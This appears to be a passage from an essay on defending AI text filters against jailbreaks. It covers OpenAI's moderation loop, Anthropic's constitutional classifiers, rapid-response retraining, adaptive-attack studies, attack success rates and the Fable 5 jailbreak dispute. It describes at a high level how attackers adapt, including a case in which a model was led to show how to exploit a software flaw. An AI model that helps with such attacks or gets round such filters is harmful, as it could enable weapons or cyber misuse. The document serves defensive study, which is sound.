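Old attacks clearly started working again in only one experiment, the digit experiment in which the defender discarded them after each round. Where defenders kept old attacks and researchers tested for forgetting, the researchers found little or none. No team varied only the defender's memory, so these results don't prove that keeping old attacks prevents forgetting, but they agree with the theory and the 2004 simulation. Keeping old attacks is also practical in most of these settings, but it did not stop new ones. The digit classifier that faced the generator kept every earlier drawing and was still easy to fool after 30 rounds.

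Only Li and colleagues' procedure ended because the attack found nothing new, and there the attacker was a fixed calculation. In the other experiments, people, generators and Go programs kept finding failures. An attacker may also fail because it is stuck, even though the defender still has weaknesses. Three of the nine attackers in the Go experiment did poorly against the program they had trained to beat, but the last attacker beat every version, so the researchers don't think those three versions were any stronger. A defender who watched only the current attacker's success rate would have concluded too early that the program was secure. One check is to train a separate attacker from an earlier starting point, though in Go the attacker that had continued through all the rounds was more dangerous when the program searched deeply.

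A defender therefore needs to know how many old attacks still work and how long a new one takes to find. Retraining reliably reduces the number of old attacks that work. There is less evidence about its effect on the time needed to find new ones, because most teams gave the attacker a fixed allowance and reported how often the attacker succeeded. The clearest measurement is the increase from 13 to 26 minutes, which would deter almost nobody on its own. If a defender could double the time ten more times, finding a failure would take over 400 hours, and many attackers would give up. But nobody has yet shown that the doubling can be repeated. The gains in the network-traffic experiment shrank with every round, and writers in the third round of *Adversarial NLI* found failures about as quickly as in the second.

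## From 2022: text filters around language models

Companies that offer language models to the public usually place classifiers around them. One may check the user's input and another the model's output, and the system refuses or stops if either flags text as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards.

The attacker is in a similar position to the spammer of 2004. Text consists of separate words, so the attacker can't change it in tiny steps along a gradient. The attacker also isn't limited to small changes, so a certified radius around one wording would not protect against the same request in entirely different words.

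However, the attacker needs an input that passes the filter and still gets a useful answer from the model, and these aims can conflict. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured this conflict in the company's model Claude Opus 4. The model normally got 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions right, but its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of jailbreak. The loss varied so much that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that do less damage to the answers.

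The correct label can also depend on facts outside the text. A request for help breaking into a computer system may come from a criminal or from a tester the owner has hired. Anthropic says its cybersecurity filters block such requests from everyone until the company can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

### OpenAI's loop of scoring, labelling and retraining

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some of this content is very rare. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats.

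The team therefore used the classifier itself to look for training examples:

1. They took a large random sample of recent traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest classifier.
2. They chose some texts at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
3. People labelled the chosen texts, and the team added them to the training data for the next version.

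This is active learning again. It found up to 22 times as many examples of rare categories, and performance on those categories improved up to tenfold.

The loop is less effective at finding successful attacks. A text that completely fools the classifier scores near zero, so it isn't selected as suspicious or uncertain, and only the random part of the selection can pick it up. If such texts are as rare as hateful threats, reviewers would have to read thousands of ordinary prompts to find one.

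The classifier also learned misleading shortcuts. Early versions labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial sentences that applied the same negative descriptions to groups of people and to objects such as a "black blanket". The average score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect.

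### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English. It might permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training wrote both permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The team translated and paraphrased these, applied known jailbreaks to them, and had a language model generate further attacks. They trained the filters on the results, along with a large amount of harmless text to limit false positives. To cover a new danger, the defender can change the rules and generate new training data.

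The output filter checks an answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic tested a first version by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and offered up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works on nearly all questions in a field. No submission answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

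That version also refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, while the model alone refused 14%. The people who spent thousands of hours attacking the system were therefore testing the earlier, stricter version.

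### Less computing and fewer refusals

Further testing revealed weaknesses in the 2025 design, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced its separate filters with one that judges each answer together with the request. This took 50% more computing. They then reduced the computing by having a small filter screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger filter. Many false alarms from the small filter are acceptable because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

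In the final system, the first filter is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the language model already computed while generating text. By one estimate in the paper, a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter, and the system then combines both scores. This works well partly because the two filters tend to make different mistakes.

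The table compares four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing, relative to the first | Real traffic refused | Attack queries | Serious jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
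| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cheap filter, then expensive filter | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The first row shows a newer build of the 2025 design, which explains its lower refusal rate. A service with ten million requests a day would refuse 38,000 of them at a rate of 0.38% and 5,000 at 0.05%.

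The savings are clear, but the evidence that the final system is harder to beat is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average. If the queries were independent, they would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, the average would be 1.7, so finding only one is almost no evidence of improvement over that system.

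Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Attackers in the paid programme had also failed to find one for the third system, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result depended on who was attacking, as it had with Redwood Research's injury classifier.

### Retraining on a single example

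A defender can try to repair the filter quickly after each new attack instead of trying to stop every attack in advance. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach on six kinds of jailbreak. They gave the defender one successful example of each kind. A language model wrote 1,000 variations on each example, and the defender retrained an input filter on these variations and harmless requests.

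The success rate of new attacks of the same six kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. For a modified form of each attack, which the defender had not seen, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. When the defender retrained on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with all the variations.

A single correction can evidently move a text filter's boundary a long way, probably because the filter is itself a language model and has already learned that differently worded requests can mean the same thing. A simpler defence that blocked text matching certain patterns also did well on the original attacks but much worse on the modified ones.

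However, the modified attacks were not designed to beat the retrained filter. The defender adapted last, which was also why the corrected spam filter of 2004 looked so good. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the retraining works might design attacks to exploit it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model will read. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

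One defence, MetaSecAlign, trains the model on known attacks. Only 2% of the attacks in a fixed test set succeeded against it, but 96% of adapted attacks did. Four of the twelve defences were separate filters. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Many of the successful inputs looked so ordinary that a filter could not have caught them without flagging much more harmless text.

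People were even better attackers than the automated methods. More than 500 took part in an online competition. On a selected group of tasks, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. With images, simple programs had usually done better than people.

These results closely resemble those for image defences between 2017 and 2020, and Nasr and colleagues draw the same lesson, that success against a fixed list of old attacks is poor evidence of security. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their study doesn't show how Anthropic's filters would have done, because it didn't test them, and at least three of the four filters it did test were built on BERT, a much older and smaller language model. It also tested whether an attacker with ample computing power could beat a defence, not what resources an attack would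 need. All twelve defences stayed fixed throughout.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar pattern in two deployed models, using automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all those that used fixed disguises, but attacks that adapted to the model's answers caused most of the remaining failures.

### Fifteen attempts instead of one

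Jain, Hartmann and Li's benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. A language model attacked AI agents in 21 scenarios and could change its approach after each reply. The defending agent treated every message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 turns.

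Much of this increase could come from repetition alone. An attacker with a 1% chance on each of 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 14% of the time without learning anything from the replies. Whether or not the attacker learns, a test that allows only one attempt greatly understates the risk from someone who can keep trying.

The averages also obscure weaknesses in particular scenarios. Overall, attacks succeeded in 8.3% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, too small a difference to rank the two models. But in one scenario, attacks on Claude succeeded 60% of the time (95% confidence interval: 36% to 80%), compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Three different attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

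By autumn 2026, a single attack on some leading models had a low but nonzero chance of success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, reports a 1.4% chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra when the attacker wants help with chemical weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance is 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

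A defender who keeps records can interrupt such a series of attempts. If the company closed an account after ten failed attempts, an attacker facing the 1.4% rate would have a 13% chance of success per account and would need about five accounts to reach an even chance. Honest users could lose their accounts too, as with the detectors that watched for similar queries to an image classifier. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a business that sends 20,000 harmless requests would get about ten refusals, enough to close its account. The company would have to consider how often an account's requests are refused and what those requests were for, as well as the total number of refusals.

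Hiding refusals from attackers would give them less to learn from, but it would also mislead honest users. In June 2026, Anthropic dropped a policy that secretly limited the use of Claude Fable 5 for AI research (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic tells users when its cybersecurity filter blocks a request to Fable 5.

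### Moving the boundary in both directions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters deliberately set to block many probably harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that the company would have preferred to allow. Lowering the earlier spam filter's threshold from 10 to 5 created the same kind of margin.

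As a result, people can disagree about whether a filter has failed. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker, widely available models could do the same things.

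Within three weeks of the launch, the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't cover new techniques. The new filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

In August, Anthropic moved another filter's boundary the other way, to let Fable 5 answer more biology questions. At launch, the filter had blocked almost all of them, and the system passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, the system then passed about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. Retraining can therefore correct false positives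 as well as missed attacks, and a company that expects to retrain its filter can start with a strict one and relax it later.

### When one success is enough

Quick updates work best when each failure does little harm. Peng and colleagues point out that the defender then has time to notice an attack and repair the filter before the damage adds up. An update can't take back an answer the attacker has already received, and they say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer could cause great harm.

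Sharma and colleagues argue that the most serious dangers usually require many answers. A non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon would need detailed, reliable help with many steps, and could not tell which answers were wrong. If a project needs eight answers and a narrow jailbreak has an independent 50% chance of obtaining each one, the attacker gets all eight only 0.4% of the time, and every failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because it works for every step. The argument is also weaker in cybersecurity, where one previously unknown flaw in widely used software can be enough.

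Anthropic has drafted a scale for deciding which jailbreaks need the fastest response. It runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic may raise the rating if a single output is dangerous enough by itself. The rating depends partly on the date. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone could find the flaw with other tools, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system in November 2026.

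A defender also has to learn of an attack before repairing the filter. Amazon's researchers reported theirs, but a criminal would not. Peng and colleagues assumed that the defender could identify harmful answers by checking them after the model had sent them. If that check makes the same mistakes as the filter, nobody will notice the attack in the logs. Anthropic now monitors usage after the fact and invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. It thinks complete protection is probably impossible, and hopes that it and its partners will find the major jailbreaks first.

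Even a company that updates quickly protects only its own models, and an attacker who needs just one capable model can choose whichever is easiest to break. The research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each.
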